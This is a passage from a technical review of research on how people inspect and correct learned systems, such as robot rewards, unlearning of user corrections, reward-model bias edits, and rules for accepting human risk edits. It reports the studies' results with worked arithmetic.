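Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people respond differently to giving feedback on matters of opinion, such as which words best identify a topic, than to correcting obvious errors. This is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways, such as using text instead of images. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), giving feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy even when the system improved.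 People's impressions can evidently be wrong in either direction, so a caretaker's sense that the robot has been better lately is weak evidence that a correction worked.

### When the next task exposes an error

Even a fair comparison covers only the situations someone thought to include. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system that changes the features in a robot's reward when a person types a correction. The paper illustrates the problem with a robot arm carrying coffee through five scenes:

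- The table holds only a bowl. The user wrongly thinks the bowl matters and tells the robot to stay near it, so FLEX adds distance to the bowl as a feature.
- A laptop appears. The user asks the robot not to spill coffee on it, and FLEX adds distance to the laptop.
- The bowl and laptop now overlap, so the old instruction pulls the arm towards the laptop. The user says to ignore the bowl, and FLEX removes that feature.
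- A phone lies where it overlaps the laptop. The robot avoids both, although its reward contains nothing about phones, and the user approves.
- The laptop is gone, and the robot no longer avoids the phone. After another correction, FLEX broadens the laptop feature to cover all electronics.

The user's approval in the fourth scene was reasonable because the path was right. But a reward that covers only laptops produces the same path as one that covers all electronics whenever a laptop and another electronic device are together. The stairwell robot could have a similar fault if its reward penalised stairs but not other open edges. It would avoid a loading dock beside the stairs but might drive off one on another floor.

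FLEX limits the build-up of irrelevant features in three steps. A language model adds a feature only if the existing ones don't cover the correction. It then replaces features that are too narrow with broader ones. Finally, it checks each feature and removes any that the task doesn't need.

Twelve people, five of whom had little or no experience with robots, each used FLEX and two alternatives. One alternative, ALGAE, could only add features, while the other started with a long list of features and could only remove them. With each system, participants typed corrections for a simulated arm over five successive scenes. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for task performance (p = 0.035), understanding their intent (p = 0.006) and avoiding unintended changes (p = 0.047). They rated it significantly higher than the system that only removed features just for understanding their intent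 (p = 0.031). FLEX's ratings for ease of use were higher than those of both alternatives, but not significantly.

The researchers designed the scenes so that all three operations would eventually be necessary, which favoured FLEX. Participants also watched the correct path beside the robot's current one, so they didn't have to work out what the robot should do. The researchers later combined participants' comments with expert demonstrations on a physical arm. FLEX recovered the intended reward by the end of the sequence, while the alternatives got worse as irrelevant features accumulated. In this test, the comments determined which features mattered, and the demonstrations determined how much each one mattered. FLEX doesn't distinguish between "stay away" and "stay even further away".

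The language model also makes mistakes. In 105 trials on simpler tasks, it made the wrong change 8.6% of the time when adding features, 5.7% when broadening them and 3.8% when removing them. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would contain at least one error. The interface showed participants the robot's movements but not its list of features, so they could notice an error only when it affected the robot's path. Displaying the list might have revealed the missing phone one scene earlier.

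### Undoing one person's corrections

When people do find a fault, an operator may want to remove everything that one person taught the robot. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, studied this in simulations where several scripted users corrected a robot in turn. The robot learned by copying corrected actions and did not estimate risks or rewards. Because the users were programs, the researchers could rerun the whole history without one of them. Each removal method aimed to reproduce the robot that resulted from this rerun.

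After every session, a log recorded the corrections, who made them and when, and what the robot would have done without them. It also stored a copy of the policy from before training, the number of training steps, and the random seed, a number used to reproduce the same random choices.

When users took over completely, the operator could remove one user's influence by replaying the remaining training sessions in their original order. The result was as close to the target as two training runs with different random seeds are to each other. Deleting the user's corrections and training on everything else in a single mixed pass left the robot about 30% further from the target than that. The single pass lost the order of the sessions, and later sessions have more influence on the final policy.

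Removal was harder when users only nudged the robot. The log then recorded a blend of the robot's action and the action the user wanted:

a = (1 − α) a_robot + α a_exp

Here α is the strength of the nudge. With α = 0.3, the robot's own action makes up 70% of the record. Suppose the action is the stairwell robot's sideways speed in centimetres per second, and positive numbers point away from the stairs. Alice has taught the robot to drift towards the stairs, at −10. Without her, it would have gone straight, at 0. Ben wants it to move away at 10 and nudges it:

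- with Alice's earlier teaching: 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 10 = −4
- without it: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3

Ben pushed the robot away from the stairs, but the log entry under his name is −4, a movement towards them. Deleting all of Alice's corrections leaves that entry in place, and a robot trained on it will still drift towards the stairs. If Ben had taken over completely, α would have been 1 and the entry would have been 10 in both cases.

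An operator could try to repair Ben's record by adding his logged change to the straight path. Ben changed the robot's speed by 6, from −10 to −4, so the repaired record would show a speed of 6. But on the straight path his nudge would have produced 3, because he would have had less to correct. At every strength tested in the simulations, this repair worked worse than replaying the original records. The researchers also tried rebuilding the records from the users' true preferences, which a real operator wouldn't know. For nudges of up to 0.3, this removed 43–64% of the excess influence on the robot's habits, but it barely brought the robot's actions closer to the target. Alice had also affected where the robot went, and so where Ben corrected it, and the log contains no corrections for places the robot never visited.

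The remaining influence was fairly small. For nudges between 0.2 and 0.45, the robot after replay followed the removed user's preferences in roughly 2 to 6 more test runs out of 100 than the target robot did. That might not matter for a preference about where to put a parcel, but it could for one that leads the robot past open stairs.

Another option is to stop accepting the person's corrections and let the others keep correcting the robot. Pathak and Krishna tested this with a habit that all the remaining users opposed and corrected by taking over. At first, the share of trips in which the robot showed the habit was 66 percentage points higher than the target robot's. The gap fell to 18 points after two rounds but was still 10 after eight, because training kept reusing the removed user's corrections from the replay buffer. Deleting those corrections reduced the gap to 1 point.

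The operator also has to know whose corrections to remove. With one clearly harmful user among three, replaying without each user's corrections in turn identified the right user in 85–95% of runs. With six users whose preferences were random, the same method's ranking of their influence had a correlation of only 0.25 with the true ranking when users took over. Counting each user's relevant corrections did about as well, at 0.24. Real people are less consistent than scripted users, which would probably make it harder both to remove corrections and to identify who is responsible.

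### Repaired behaviour can hide what remains

A robot can behave correctly again and still contain detectable traces of the data someone wanted to remove. In *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a physical robot arm on 130 demonstrations of moving a cup. Thirty of them taught the arm to release the cup in the wrong place, which toppled the cup. They then adjusted the trained policy towards the good demonstrations. The arm succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, compared with 20 of 20 for a policy retrained without the bad demonstrations.

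They also tested whether someone could tell that the original policy had learned from the 30 bad demonstrations, by measuring how closely the policy's actions fitted them. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. The adjusted policy scored 1, the same as before the adjustment, while retrained policies averaged 0.639. Another method made the policy fit the bad demonstrations poorly. This sometimes lowered the detection score to the level of retraining, but it moved the arm's behaviour further from that of a retrained policy. None of the edited policies matched retraining in both behaviour and detection score.

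If the caretaker only wants to reverse a mistake, 18 successes out of 20 may be good enough. But if a former colleague has withdrawn consent for the use of their demonstrations, a high success rate doesn't show that the operator has removed them. Pathak and Krishna note that a correction log and every policy saved after that person's first session also still contain their data. The operator needs the log to remove the data, and then has to delete the log and those saved policies.

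## Can the reward models behind language models be inspected and edited?

The robots in those experiments learned from a few people, and an operator could log each person's corrections by name. A chatbot's reward model may learn from tens of thousands of comparisons, so someone who sees it score a bad answer above a better one can rarely trace the mistake to one person and would have to correct the model itself.

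A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which a person (or another language model) has marked the better one. Training adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −log σ(r₊ − r₋)

Here r₊ and r₋ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, and σ converts the gap between them into a Bradley–Terry probability. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred answer is 1 point ahead and 1.31 if it is 1 point behind. Engineers can then have a language model write many answers and keep the one with the highest score, or use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely.

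Suppose the caretaker asks a chatbot how long mopped stairs need to dry. The reward model gives a short, correct answer 2.0 and a long, neatly formatted, wrong one 2.1. The caretaker knows the correct answer should score higher, but a score of 2.1 means nothing by itself, and lowering it by hand would not change how the model scores the next long, wrong answer. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *RewardExplainer* that comparing scores shows which answer a reward model prefers but not which features of the answer made the difference.

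### Building the score from named concepts

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, divide the score into ten concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. The design resembles the game-playing agents that chose actions from concepts such as "the door is open". One function estimates each concept c from the question x and the answer y. Another sets the weights w from the question alone, and the reward is

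r(x, y) = w₁(x) c₁(x, y) + … + w₁₀(x) c₁₀(x, y)

With only two of the concepts, the caretaker's example might look like this:

| Answer | Correctness (weight 2) | Verbosity (weight 0.5) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and right | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Long and wrong | 0.8 | 1 | 2.1 |

The caretaker can now see that the model rates the wrong answer's correctness at 0.8. Changing that rating to 0 lowers the answer's reward to 0.5 and raises the predicted chance that people prefer the short answer from about 48% to 82%. Setting the weight on verbosity to 0 instead raises the chance to only 60%.

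The first edit corrects only one answer, and the second applies to only one question, because the model computes new weights for each question. A lasting correction would require retraining the model or adding a rule that replaces the weight for every question.

The concepts also overlap. The model estimates correctness and truthfulness separately, so lowering one leaves the other unchanged, and a wrong answer could still score well. Formatting isn't on the list, so someone who objected to it would have to change "readability" instead, which might not have the intended effect.

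Labelling all ten concepts for every pair of answers is expensive, so an algorithm chooses which labels to request. The most successful rule picks the label with the highest expected information gain. Let p be the model's probability that the first answer is better on some concept, and H the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Averaging over plausible versions of the model,

gain = H(average p) − average H(p)

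If two versions both give p = 0.5, the gain is 0, because they agree that the comparison is a toss-up. If one gives 0.1 and the other 0.9, the average is still 0.5 but the gain is 0.53 bits, so the algorithm asks for that label. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would make the gain negative.)

Across five training runs, this rule improved the accuracy of the concepts fastest. Accuracy in predicting preferences was about the same under every rule. The main experiment compares these rules with each other and not with an ordinary reward model, so it doesn't show whether using concepts reduces accuracy, or by how much. GPT-4o, a language model, supplied the concept labels in place of people. The results show that the model can learn the named parts, but they don't show whether people can improve it by changing them.

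### Switching off features for formatting

Most existing reward models have no named concepts, but researchers can search their internal activity for something similar. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses this activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They had a language model write 500 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain text and the other with headings, bold type or lists. They then looked for features whose activity differed strongly and consistently between the two versions. Whenever the reward model scores an answer, their software sets the ten features that best fit this description to zero. The model's weights don't change, so an engineer can undo the edit by removing the software.

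Sun and colleagues tested this on six reward models with the RM-Bench benchmark. In its easy comparisons, the correct answer has the better formatting. In the normal ones, both have the same formatting, and in the hard ones, the wrong answer has the better formatting. The table shows average accuracy.

| Edit | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| Ten features switched off | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |
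| Average difference subtracted | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% |

Accuracy on normal comparisons, the fairest measure of the loss, fell by about 1 percentage point. The larger loss on easy comparisons is partly harmless, because the unedited models got some of those right for the wrong reason. A model that ignored formatting would do about equally well on all three types. The accuracy gap between easy and hard comparisons fell from about 42 points to 30, so most of the bias remained.

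The last row shows a cruder edit, which subtracts the average difference between formatted and plain answers from the model's internal activity. It gives the best result on hard comparisons but greatly reduces accuracy on the others. Two of the models reached about 81% on hard comparisons but fell to about 20% on easy ones, apparently because the edit had replaced their preference for formatted answers with a preference for plain ones. The edit would have looked very successful if tested only on hard comparisons.

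An edit that suits one reward model can harm another. Sun and colleagues found features in one model and switched them off in a second, called Tulu. Tulu's accuracy on hard comparisons rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but its overall accuracy fell from 66.5% to 60.0%. They suggest that Tulu may use the same features to judge clarity or structure.

In these experiments, the researchers chose formatting as the target and an algorithm picked the features. A person reviewing the algorithm's choices would need more than the features' automatic descriptions. One feature responds to the symbols for bold type, but its description is "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts". A reviewer who read only that might leave the feature on, thinking it measured substance.

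### Adjusting the final layer

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit only the last layer of a reward model, which computes the score as a weighted sum of internal numbers, r = w·h + b. For each unwanted attribute, they estimate a direction C in which the numbers h tend to move as the attribute increases. They then change the weights along that direction:

w′ = w − λ (w·C / C·C) C

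At λ = 0 the score is unchanged. At λ = 1 it no longer correlates with the model's internal measure of the attribute, at least on the data used to estimate C. A larger λ overcorrects.

Suppose h contains two numbers, one for correct facts and one for words, with weights of 2 and 1. Long answers tend to have more of both, so C might be (1, 2). Then w·C is 4 and C·C is 5, and at λ = 1 the new weights are 1.2 and −0.6. Extra words now lower the score, as intended, but correct facts also count for less because longer answers tend to contain more of them. At λ = 0.5 the weights are 1.6 and 0.2, which leaves some of the bias in place.

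The algorithm tries several values of λ for each attribute and keeps the one that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy by more than 2 percentage points on 13,172 comparisons held back from training. The actual loss may be smaller. The algorithm can combine up to four edits, subject to the same limit.

The researchers named seven attributes in advance: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy (agreeing with or deferring to the user). For each new set of answers, the algorithm decides which attributes to correct without seeing which answers people preferred. The table gives average accuracy for five reward models.

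| Test | Unedited | Further training (better of two methods) | Combined edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard comparisons | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

The edits beat further training on all three tests, which is impressive for a change to one layer. But an accuracy of 50.8% on Arena-StyleConflict is still no better than chance. That test consists of 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer and the longer one had at least as much formatting. A model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%, so the test can't detect overcorrection. The hard comparisons in RM-Bench have a similar weakness.

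For one of the five reward models, a single edit at λ = 1 raised accuracy on the hard comparisons by 22.8 points. The algorithm chose a different strength, presumably because λ = 1 would have broken the 2-point limit, and gained only 9.2 points. An engineer who tuned λ on the hard comparisons alone would have picked the more damaging edit.

The attributes' names are also only approximate. On average, the internal measure of an attribute had a correlation of 0.55 with the attribute as measured from the text. For one reward model, the algorithm chose the sycophancy edit first on the hard comparisons, although that benchmark varies formatting. A "sycophancy" slider in an interface would therefore change more than sycophancy.

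Liu and colleagues also tested whether the edits affected language models trained on the reward model's scores. Training with the unedited reward model lengthened one small language model's answers from an average of 274 words to 331. With the edited one, the average rose only to 285, and a language model acting as judge rated the answers' quality higher (4.53 out of 10, compared with 4.29). For a second language model, quality was almost the same with either reward model, but the judge's sycophancy rating was 0.03 with the edited one and 0.11 with the unedited one.

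### Describing the bias in words

He and colleagues train a separate language model, RewardExplainer, to explain a reward model's choices. Given two answers and which one scored higher, RewardExplainer names behaviours that might account for the difference, such as "breaks the solution into ordered steps". The researchers test each explanation by having another language model rewrite the answers. Adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower its score. Explanations that pass both tests become examples for further training.

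For one reward model, 48% of the explanations passed both tests after this training, compared with 32% before it and 36% for GPT-4o's explanations. About half still failed, so a fluent explanation doesn't guarantee that the behaviour it names affects the score. Some failures may come from poor rewrites, which can change more than that behaviour.

The method used 50 pairs of answers to identify six features that a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B may be biased toward: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's details, adding related topics, assertive language and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. To correct these biases, the researchers kept the preferred answer in each training pair, had a language model add one of the features to the rejected answer, and retrained the reward model to still prefer the original winner. They trained comparison models on the same amount of ordinary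 preference data.

| Reward model | Bias test, before | Bias test, ordinary data | Bias test, targeted data | General test, before | General test, targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% | 58.6% | 60.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% | 63.5% | 62.2% |
| Skywork | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% | 70.7% | 70.3% |

Extra data of any kind would have produced at least 60% of each gain on this bias test. The targeted data had a clearer advantage on JudgeBiasBench, where FsfairX gained 7.8 points with targeted data and 2.5 with ordinary data. General accuracy fell by at most 1.3 points.

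Retraining this way could also overcorrect. In the new pairs, the losing answer is always the one with the added behaviour, so the reward model might learn to penalise that behaviour. That would be fine for padding, but an honest statement of uncertainty is often useful. "Twenty minutes, or up to an hour in damp weather" is a better answer about the stairs than "twenty minutes".

This method is probably the easiest for a non-expert to use of those described so far. A caretaker could read the six descriptions and delete the one about uncertainty before retraining, without knowing anything about layers or weights. In the study, language models wrote, grouped and filtered the descriptions. The main experiments on concept bottlenecks, *SteerRM*, *BIASREDUCER* and *RewardExplainer* all measured model accuracy, so they provide no evidence on whether non-experts could choose good edits.

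### Comparing groups instead of editing scores

A person can also influence a reward model through the comparisons used to train it. In the usual interface, the system picks two examples and the person chooses between them. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that lets people choose what to compare and judge whole groups at once. It shows clips of behaviour in a circular chart, with similar clips close together. Grey lines mark suggested comparisons, on which several versions of the reward model disagree, and coloured lines mark comparisons already made. The person selects two groups, moves or removes any clips that don't belong, and marks the better group.

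The interface hides the predicted rewards so that they don't influence people's choices. This is sensible, since displayed values can shift people's preferences, but it also keeps users from checking the predictions for mistakes. Users give feedback but don't edit anything the reward model has learned.

Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning used both interfaces, for 21 minutes each, to teach Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to move to the right. They produced 86.7% more preferences in the same time with the new interface's groups than with the ordinary interface's single pairs, and a smaller share were wrong (10.8% compared with 12.8%). The new interface therefore produced about 167 correct preferences for every 87 from the ordinary one.

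These figures count pairs of clips, not decisions. When someone compares a group of eight clips with a group of five, the software generates eight preferences. It could generate all 40 possible pairs, but the researchers found that robots trained on every possible pair often got stuck with mediocre behaviour. Much of the speed gain therefore comes from applying each decision to several clips.

The robots trained with the group interface earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for the ordinary one, but the study was too small for this difference to be statistically significant. The researchers also ran simulations in which programs replaced people and every method received the same number of preferences. Groups chosen by the algorithm produced worse robots than single pairs did. Groups chosen to cover the whole range from bad to good behaviour produced somewhat better robots than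 single pairs, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.078). The programs chose those groups using the true rewards, which a person could only estimate by watching the clips.

Even these experts found the group interface harder to use. One, who trained an excellent robot with each interface, called the group one "more cognitively demanding". Kompatscher and colleagues recommend it for well-trained users and fewer than 200 clips at a time. They doubt the chart would work for language models, which have a far larger range of behaviour.

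## When should a system accept a person's edit?

An interface that turns one decision into eight preferences will also turn one wrong decision into eight wrong preferences. Any system that lets people change what it has learned therefore needs a rule for which edits to apply immediately, which to check and which to refuse. A strict rule keeps out bad edits but makes good ones slower and more tiresome to enter. How strict the rule should be depends on what the agent could lose. Mistakenly lowering a risk estimate usually does far more harm than mistakenly raising it.

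### What a wrong edit costs

Suppose someone has fitted a gate to the stairs, so the short route is safe and worth 7. If a caretaker wrongly raises its risk estimate, the shield blocks it and the robot takes the long route, worth 3, so it loses 4 points a trip. Suppose instead that the caretaker marks a route as safe when the robot is certain to fall on it. That route is worth 7 − 50 = −43, which is 46 points less than the long one.

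These figures show how reliable a "safe" label has to be. If p is the chance that the label is right, following it pays on average only when

4p − 46(1 − p) > 0

or when p is above 0.92. The crowdworkers who judged hints for Mandel and colleagues reached a precision of 27% with the baseline task and 87% with the best version. At 87%, the robot would lose an average of 2.5 points for each label it followed. This is only an illustration, since a misleading hint is not a fall, and the answer depends heavily on what "unsafe" means. If it means a fall risk of 0.20, a wrong label costs 6 points (3 compared with −3), and the label has to be right only 60% of the time.

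Warnings, by contrast, are worth obeying even when they are probably wrong. A correct "unsafe" label saves 46 points and a wrong one loses 4, so the robot should obey a warning that has more than an 8% chance of being right. Mandel and colleagues likewise write that they would rather mark many safe situations as unsafe than a single unsafe one as safe. They don't say how many, but in this example the number would be 11.

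But these sums cover only one trip. A robot that obeys a wrong warning loses 4 points on every trip, and after 12 trips it has lost more than it would have lost by falling. It won't discover the mistake either, because it no longer uses the passage. A system could reasonably accept cautious edits at once, as long as it flags them for later review.

### Weighing an edit against the records

A system can also combine the person's figure with its own, giving each a weight that reflects its reliability. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, provides a simple way to do this. Treat the person's figure e as a starting belief worth m imaginary crossings, and the robot's record of k falls in n crossings as the evidence. If the starting belief has a standard mathematical form called a beta distribution, the combined estimate is

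(k + m·e) / (n + m)

Suppose the robot has recorded one fall in 50 crossings and the caretaker puts the risk at 0.20. If the caretaker's judgement is worth 10 crossings, the combined estimate is 3/60, or 0.05, and the shield still allows the short route. If it is worth 50, the estimate is 11/100, or 0.11, and the shield blocks the route. The decision changes when the judgement is worth 25 crossings.

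This formula treats cautious and incautious edits alike. It doesn't need to favour caution, because the shield's limit of 0.08 already reflects how harmful a fall would be. A system that inflated the risk estimate and kept the low limit would count that harm twice.

Choosing m is the hard part. A system could base it on how well the person's past edits matched later experience, but it would need many edits to measure this. The system may also need to give the robot's records less weight than their number alone would justify, for instance if the robot's tilt sensor misses some falls.

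The formula also assumes that the person's figure is independent of the robot's records, which may not be true if the person has seen the robot's estimate. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to forecast students' percentile ranks in a maths test. Those who first saw a statistical model's forecast, and could use it as they liked, differed from it by 8 percentiles on average, compared with 19 for those who didn't see it.

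If a caretaker sees 0.02 and then enters 0.05, the new figure may be partly based on the robot's estimate, in which case the formula counts the same crossings twice. Asking for the caretaker's figure before showing the robot's would avoid this. It would also stop errors in the display from influencing the answer. In the study by Shefin and colleagues, those errors ranged from 33% to 63% for risk.

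### Reducing caution without human edits

People would have less reason to lower risk estimates if the estimates weren't too high. Bharadhwaj and colleagues designed their safety critic to overestimate danger. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) argue that this can make large areas look almost equally dangerous, so the agent can't tell which way is safer. Their Uncertain Safety Critic adds most of its caution where the critic has little data and the predicted cost is high.

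To measure uncertainty, the algorithm calculates how strongly one more example would change the critic, given the examples it already has. In the simplest case, where each place has its own weight in the critic, the score for a place is

u = 1 / (number of recorded visits + δ)

where δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With δ set to 1 for easy arithmetic, a place with 50 visits scores about 0.02 and an unvisited one scores 1. The strength of the added caution is log(1 + u), which is about 0.02 for the familiar place and 0.69 for the new one. The algorithm doubles this wherever the predicted cost is above average.

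Bethell and colleagues tested the method in simulation, without human edits. The table gives average rewards and costs for two tasks in which a car presses buttons while avoiding hazards.

| Method | CarButton1 reward | CarButton1 cost | CarButton2 reward | CarButton2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety critic | 6.20 | 9.50 | 7.51 | 10.30 |
| Ordinary safety critic | 5.12 | 5.96 | 2.48 | 4.04 |
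| Conservative critic | 5.48 | 5.57 | 6.45 | 6.49 |
| Uncertain Safety Critic | 6.38 | 6.01 | 7.69 | 6.32 |

The paper's claimed cost reduction of nearly 40% on CarButton1 is relative to the agent with no safety critic. Compared with the new method, the conservative critic had a slightly lower cost on that task and a slightly higher one on CarButton2, but both differences are small next to the reported spreads of 2 to 3 points. On these tasks, the new method mainly got more reward than the conservative critic for about the same cost.

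A system could use the same uncertainty score to decide how much weight to give an edit, accepting larger changes where the critic has little data. However, the score can detect missing data but not incorrect data. If the tilt sensor recorded every fall as a safe crossing, the critic would rate the stairs as safe with low uncertainty, and the system would give little weight to the caretaker's correction even though the critic's estimate was dangerously wrong.

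The method also estimates costs for less familiar situations from similar, better-known ones. This step lowered costs on all six tasks in the paper, but it could estimate the same low risk for an unvisited top stair as for the flat floor beside it.

How much caution a system needs also depends on how well its overseer can recognise danger. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), an agent scores each action as its usefulness minus λ times the overseer's level of concern, and has a baseline action known to be safe. Let B be the largest amount by which any action's usefulness can exceed the baseline's, and let κ be the smallest amount by which the overseer's concern about a harmful action exceeds its concern about the baseline. The agent avoids all harmful actions if λ is at least B/κ.

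In the stairwell example, the short route looks up to 4 points better than the long one, so B is 4. Suppose the caretaker's concern is 0.8 for the stairs, 0.1 for the ramp and 0 for the detours. A λ of 5 is enough to keep the robot off the stairs, and it takes only 0.5 from the ramp's score. If the caretaker rated the stairs at 0.1 as well, λ would have to be 40. That would take 4 points from the ramp, which beats its detour by only 2.5. A caretaker who can't tell the two places apart can therefore keep the robot off the stairs only by also sending it on a needless detour around the ramp.

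### When people overweight rare harms

People often give small risks more weight than their probability justifies. Cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people choose under uncertainty, can describe this with the curve

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ)

where p is the probability and w(p) is the weight a person gives it. At γ = 0.61, a probability of 0.20 gets a weight of 0.26, but one of 0.03 gets 0.12. Someone who weighed risks like this would react to the ramp as though it were four times as dangerous. The theory also allows for loss aversion, and in one well-known version a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain.

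A learning algorithm that ignores these tendencies may infer the wrong preferences. If a caretaker steers the robot away from the ramp, for example, the algorithm might infer that the penalty for a fall is far greater than 50. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, using a simulated robot moving among pedestrians. Programs acting as users chose between pairs of actions, each with a range of outcomes from 50 simulated runs.

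When these programs overweighted rare harms, a learner that allowed for this matched their choices much more closely than one that assumed they weighted outcomes by probability. When the programs did weight outcomes by probability, the second, simpler learner did better. Tung and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

The experiment counted agreement with the simulated user as success, even when that user was too cautious. A system deciding whether to accept an edit has to separate what the person knows about a risk from how much they dislike it, which the experiment treats as one preference. A caretaker who enters 0.12 for the ramp may know something about it, or may dislike even small risks. That dislike may be reasonable, but it belongs in the penalty for a fall or in the shield's limit, because a probability that includes it will no longer match how often the robot actually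 falls. Asking separately how often the robot would fall and how bad a fall would be might help separate them.

People may also be reluctant to approve anything new. In *Better safe than sorry* (2016), people chose inputs to an unknown function, and some had to respect a safety threshold. They mostly stayed near inputs they had already tried and did not tend to expand the set they knew to be safe. A robot that depended on such people to lower its risk estimates might rarely try a new route.

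### Limiting the size of an edit

Dietvorst and colleagues tested limits on edits directly, but with forecasts rather than an agent's risk estimates. Participants knew that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose to use the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, but 76% did when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles.

A second experiment, with 816 people, varied how far they could adjust the model's forecasts. The share who chose to use the model was 47% when they couldn't adjust it, and 71%, 71% and 68% when they could adjust it by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles. People apparently wanted some control over the forecasts but didn't much mind how little.

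In a third experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts, learned how accurate they had been, and then chose a method for ten more.

| Method chosen | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Adjust the model by up to 10 | 17.90 |
| Use the model unchanged | 18.20 |
| Adjust the model freely | 20.25 |
| Use own forecasts only | 24.50 |

Because people picked their own method, the groups in the table may have differed in skill. But the researchers randomly offered some people limited adjustment and others free adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment were also more accurate overall. In the first round, people were about equally satisfied with limited and free adjustment.

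The adjustments did not make the model significantly more accurate (17.90 compared with 18.20). Nearly all the benefit came from persuading people to use the model, so these results don't show that edits can correct a bad estimate. The model had learned from data on thousands of students, and the participants had no information that it lacked. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments can improve accuracy when people have important information that the algorithm lacks.

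Suppose a caretaker wants to stop a robot from using the stairs, and the robot estimates the risk at 0.02. If the system limited each edit to a change of 0.05, the caretaker could raise the risk only to 0.07, and the robot would keep using the stairs. With a limit of 0.10, they could raise it to 0.12, and the shield would block the route. A designer could avoid this problem by limiting only edits that lower a risk.

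Some people may trust an algorithm without encouragement. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, and in earlier work by Dietvorst and colleagues, most people chose the algorithm if they hadn't seen it perform. Letting people adjust the model can increase this trust. In the third experiment, 30% of the people who could adjust the model in the first round then chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who couldn't. This helps if the model is good, but it could make people less likely to question a fall risk of 0.02.

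### Adjusting what the person asked for

A system could replace a dangerous edit with the closest value it estimates to be safe, instead of refusing the edit. Researchers don't appear to have tested this on edits, but *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) tested something similar on steering and braking. In the study, 83 people drove in a racing simulator with no help, with a "last-resort" filter or with a "human-centred" one. Both filters used the same learned estimate of the margin the car could keep from the edge of the track and from other cars.

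The last-resort filter does nothing until that margin reaches zero, then takes over completely. The human-centred filter makes the smallest change to the driver's input u that satisfies

Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x)

V(x) is the best margin the car can still keep from its current state x, and Q(x, u) is the best it can keep after the input u. Suppose V is 10 and γ is 0.8. The filter accepts any input that leaves a margin of at least 8. If the driver's input would leave only 5, the filter replaces it with the nearest input that leaves 8.

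The human-centred filter intervened for 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the last-resort filter, but changed the driver's input less on average (0.184 compared with 0.305, where each control runs from −1 to 1). Drivers who used it felt significantly more in control than those with the last-resort filter, and found the drive smoother and more satisfying. They also had significantly fewer failures than drivers with no help, but the two filters did not differ significantly in safety.

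Oh and colleagues also conclude that their filter doesn't reduce drivers' sense of control compared with having no filter. This conclusion is weaker because it rests on finding no significant difference between groups of 29 and 25 people, and drivers without help reported the most control on average. The researchers warn that drivers could come to rely on the filter and fail to develop their own skills.

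Arrows on the screen showed drivers the size and direction of each correction. An interface for editing risks would also need to show how the system changed an edit. If a caretaker entered 0.005 for the stairs and the system stored 0.05, the interface would have to display the stored figure. Otherwise, the caretaker would wrongly believe that the system had accepted 0.005.

### Reasons, tests and second opinions

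Designers can combine several checks, and each asks something different of the user.

| Rule | Cost to the user | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only edits that add caution | Nobody can correct a false alarm | Blocking systems work this way, but apparently without a comparison with two-way editing |
| Limit the size of an edit | A large error needs several edits or an expert | More accurate than free adjustment of forecasts |
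| Ask for a reason | Extra effort, and good edits that people don't bother to justify | Higher precision among crowdworkers, in small samples |
| Test in simulation | Waiting, then judging the result | Helped people reject harmful updates, if the test showed the right situation |
| Require a second person | Delay and someone else's time | In use at a child-welfare hotline, without a controlled comparison |

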